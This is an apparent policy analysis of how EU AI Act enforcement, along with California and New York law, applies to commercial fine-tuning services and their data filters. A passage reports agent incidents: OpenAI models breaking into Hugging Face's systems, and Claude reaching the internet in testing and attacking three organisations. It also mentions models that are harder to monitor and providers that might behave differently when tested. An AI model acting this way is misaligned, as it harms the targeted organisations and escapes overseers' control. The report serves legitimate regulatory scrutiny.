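| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, generally available for tuning since 20 November 2026 | A possible gap, if that model is a frontier model |
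| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for existing customers until at least April 2027, and a model of its own | Nothing about GPT-4.1, because the framework has to cover only Microsoft's own frontier models |
| Meta | Released weights, which others tune; Google Cloud offered Llama 3.1 in June 2026 | A possible gap, if a released model is a frontier model, though Meta cannot screen files that customers upload to other companies |

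For Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral, a reader would first have to find out whether they sell tuning of a covered model at all.

It can be hard to tell whether a tunable model is covered, because neither state requires developers to publish how much compute they used. A transparency report on the model is weak evidence that its developer considers it a frontier model, since companies also issue model cards voluntarily.

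An explicit statement that a company offers no tuning is more informative than silence, but it can also mislead. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI could truthfully write that it accepts no new tuning jobs, even if Microsoft is still tuning GPT-4.1 and models tuned for earlier customers are still running. A useful statement would also cover partners' services and existing tuned models.

A missing document is even weaker evidence under the Code, because a signatory that has published no summary of its Model Report may have decided that one was unnecessary.

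### A poor start on training-data summaries

Every provider must publish a summary of its training content. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through this summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Commission could not yet fine anyone. By late August, many developers had still published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

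Large companies were slow to comply even with this clear duty, so they probably won't volunteer details of their tuning services under the Code's much looser one. But a company may be reluctant to describe its training data because it fears copyright claims, a reason that wouldn't apply to describing its data filter.

### How the AI Office could investigate a tuning service

If the AI Office doubts a vendor's claim that its filter stops customers from training a systemic-risk model to help with biological weapons, it will probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission describes technical discussions as the Office's "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

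Its mildest formal power is a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand the documents a provider has drawn up and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In this case, the Office could ask how many files the filter had rejected and how many harmful ones had got through in tests, because the answers bear on whether the vendor has mitigated the risk. It would find the same questions harder to justify for a model without systemic risk, since the basic duties in Article 53 don't clearly cover tuning safeguards.

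The Office can send such a request only to the provider of the model concerned, so an open-weight host does not have to answer one. If officials wanted to know how Microsoft screens files for jobs on an OpenAI model, they would have to ask OpenAI under the article, and OpenAI might not know.

If the provider's answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk across the EU, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. Before asking for access, the Office may question the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

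Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get the same access to the model as the provider's employees, including its weights and the infrastructure that runs it. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but this access would be enough for two useful tests. Evaluators could upload a harmful training file through the tuning service, as a customer would, to see whether the filter stops it. They could also tune the weights directly to find out how dangerous the model becomes without its refusals.

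The Commission may also require the provider to disable logs that would record the evaluators' access, which makes it harder for the provider to spot the test and behave differently. But if a tuning service relies on its logs to detect misuse, turning them all off would remove one of the safeguards under test. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation, so the evaluators could leave on the logs needed to detect misuse.

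If the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission could require the vendor to reduce the risk, perhaps by vetting its tuning customers. *Article 93* also lets it restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission orders mitigations but does not expressly require one before it restricts sales. All these measures must be necessary and appropriate, though, and a company ordered to stop selling tuning before any evaluation would no doubt argue that the order was neither.

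In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives a false answer or none, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

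The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. A request for information about the conduct restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider that left its tuning service out of a Model Report could therefore still be fined after it stopped selling tuning.

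None of these powers gives the public a right to see the vendor's answers. Even an order to comply with Article 53 could not make a company publish more than that article already requires.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, sees directly how the Office deals with them. Judging by the letters, the Office seemed to expect companies to have already prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

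Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the EU's information requests to AI companies in an interview with Euractiv on 26 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed them again at a press briefing on 1 September, according to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

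Euractiv connects the figure of 30 companies with the AI Office's questions about copyright, not its questions about how companies keep dangerous models safe. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen didn't name those developers, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months.

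The reported safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models against theft, by people or by AI, including through physical security
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

None of the questions is about fine-tuning. The question about monitoring comes closest, because a vendor's full answer should include the tuned models it runs for customers. But a vendor might describe only how it monitors its main chatbot, and an official who had not asked about tuning might not notice the omission. The question about outside evaluators could also be relevant if they had tested the tuning service.

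The AI Office may have gone further in its additional Article 55 questions. A natural question would be how signatories meet the Code's requirement on fine-tuning attacks, but no published account of the letters shows that the office asked it.

### Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI agents, which the German news-agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) described as out of control. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

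The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. None of the reported questions concerns customer tuning, and in the reported accounts neither company has attributed the attacks to a customer's tuned model. If either company tightened its tuning service in response to the incidents, its answer about changed safety practices might include that change.

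Stanciuc summarised a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month, though they might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during a company's internal tests. That dispute would matter less for a tuning service than in these cases, because a vendor that sells tuning to the public has already put the model on the market and could hardly call the service research. Investigators of a harmful tuning job would instead examine what the vendor had promised to do about such jobs and whether it had done it.

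Checking those promises may be difficult. Uuk also reported that three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter to EU leaders, pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build its capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results. A vendor's claim about its tuning filter needs the same kind of check, because officials can't learn how the filter handles a file designed to deceive it just by reading the company's description.

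### Complaints and whistleblowing

Firms that build AI systems on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if they think the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has a form for this, which a firm fills in, signs and sends by email. It is one of three channels, which differ in who can use them:

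| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Can they stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints by downstream providers | Firms that build an AI system on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a model provider, or to a provider of systems the AI Office supervises | Harmful practices and other possible breaches | Yes |

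The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so an independent researcher who finds that a vendor's filter does not work cannot use the tool to complain about the vendor's duties as a model provider. The researcher could still write to the AI Office, but that is not a formal complaint channel.

The software firm that tuned a model to answer support tickets might find that its model now answers dangerous questions the original refused, and suspect that the vendor knew tuning could have this effect. Article 53 entitles firms building on a model to a good understanding of its limitations, so the firm could complain that the vendor should have warned it.

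*Article 89*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, would require the firm to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, set out the facts and identify the provisions it thinks the vendor has broken. The firm could attach its own tests of the model from before and after tuning, which would show how tuning changed the model but not what the vendor knew beforehand. It has no right to the vendor's internal test results, but the AI Office could use its legal power to request them.

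If the firm complained and the Commission agreed that the vendor had broken Article 53, the Commission could require the vendor to comply, which might mean giving the firm a proper warning about tuning. Getting a description of the vendor's data filter this way would be much harder.

The complaint would not entitle the firm to see the vendor's answers to the AI Office either. Under the procedural regulation, the company accused of the breach gets access to the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see documents in full. The firm that complained is entitled only to give its views before the Commission closes proceedings that began with its complaint.

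Complaining also carries a commercial risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that a complaining firm must give its name, that the vendor can read the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the case. A small firm whose product depends on the vendor's model may therefore decide not to complain.

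The whistleblower tool has more potential to reveal weak fine-tuning safeguards. For example, an engineer at a vendor could tell the AI Office that the company switches off its filter for large customers, and attach internal documents. Officials can ask follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox without learning who the engineer is. An engineer at an open-weight host may not be able to use the tool, because the host may not be a provider and hosting a developer's model may not count as a professional connection to the developer.

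The public would not see these reports directly. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to treat information from all three channels confidentially.

### Enforcement in California and New York

California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties under the TFAIA since January 2026. California's November suit against OpenAI relies at least partly on the state's unfair-competition law. A court case could reveal more about a tuning service than a published framework does, because evidence filed in court often becomes public. An attorney general can also investigate without announcing it, so California could have asked questions about fine-tuning even if there is no public case about it.

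A California case about fine-tuning would probably be easier to bring over a false statement than over an omission. The attorney general could compare the statement with the company's records, without having to persuade a court that the law requires developers to mention fine-tuning.

New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. If the state's new office uses its disclosure form for large developers to ask whether customers can tune a developer's frontier models, that could be an early sign of the office's interest in fine-tuning.

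### What confidentiality hides

Companies send most of what they tell the AI Office through EU SEND, a document-exchange platform. The European Commission requires model providers to use it for documents related to their duties, and says that it keeps the documents confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company's Model Report describes its tuning service, whether a company updated its report before opening tuning to customers, or how often harmful training files got past a filter in tests.

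Outsiders also cannot rule out that officials have already asked about fine-tuning. The Commission has not published the full text of its August letters, and the companies it left out may have answered questions about fine-tuning in earlier discussions. If so, the AI Office may know a good deal about which vendors screen their customers' data well, but customers choosing between those vendors have no way to find out.
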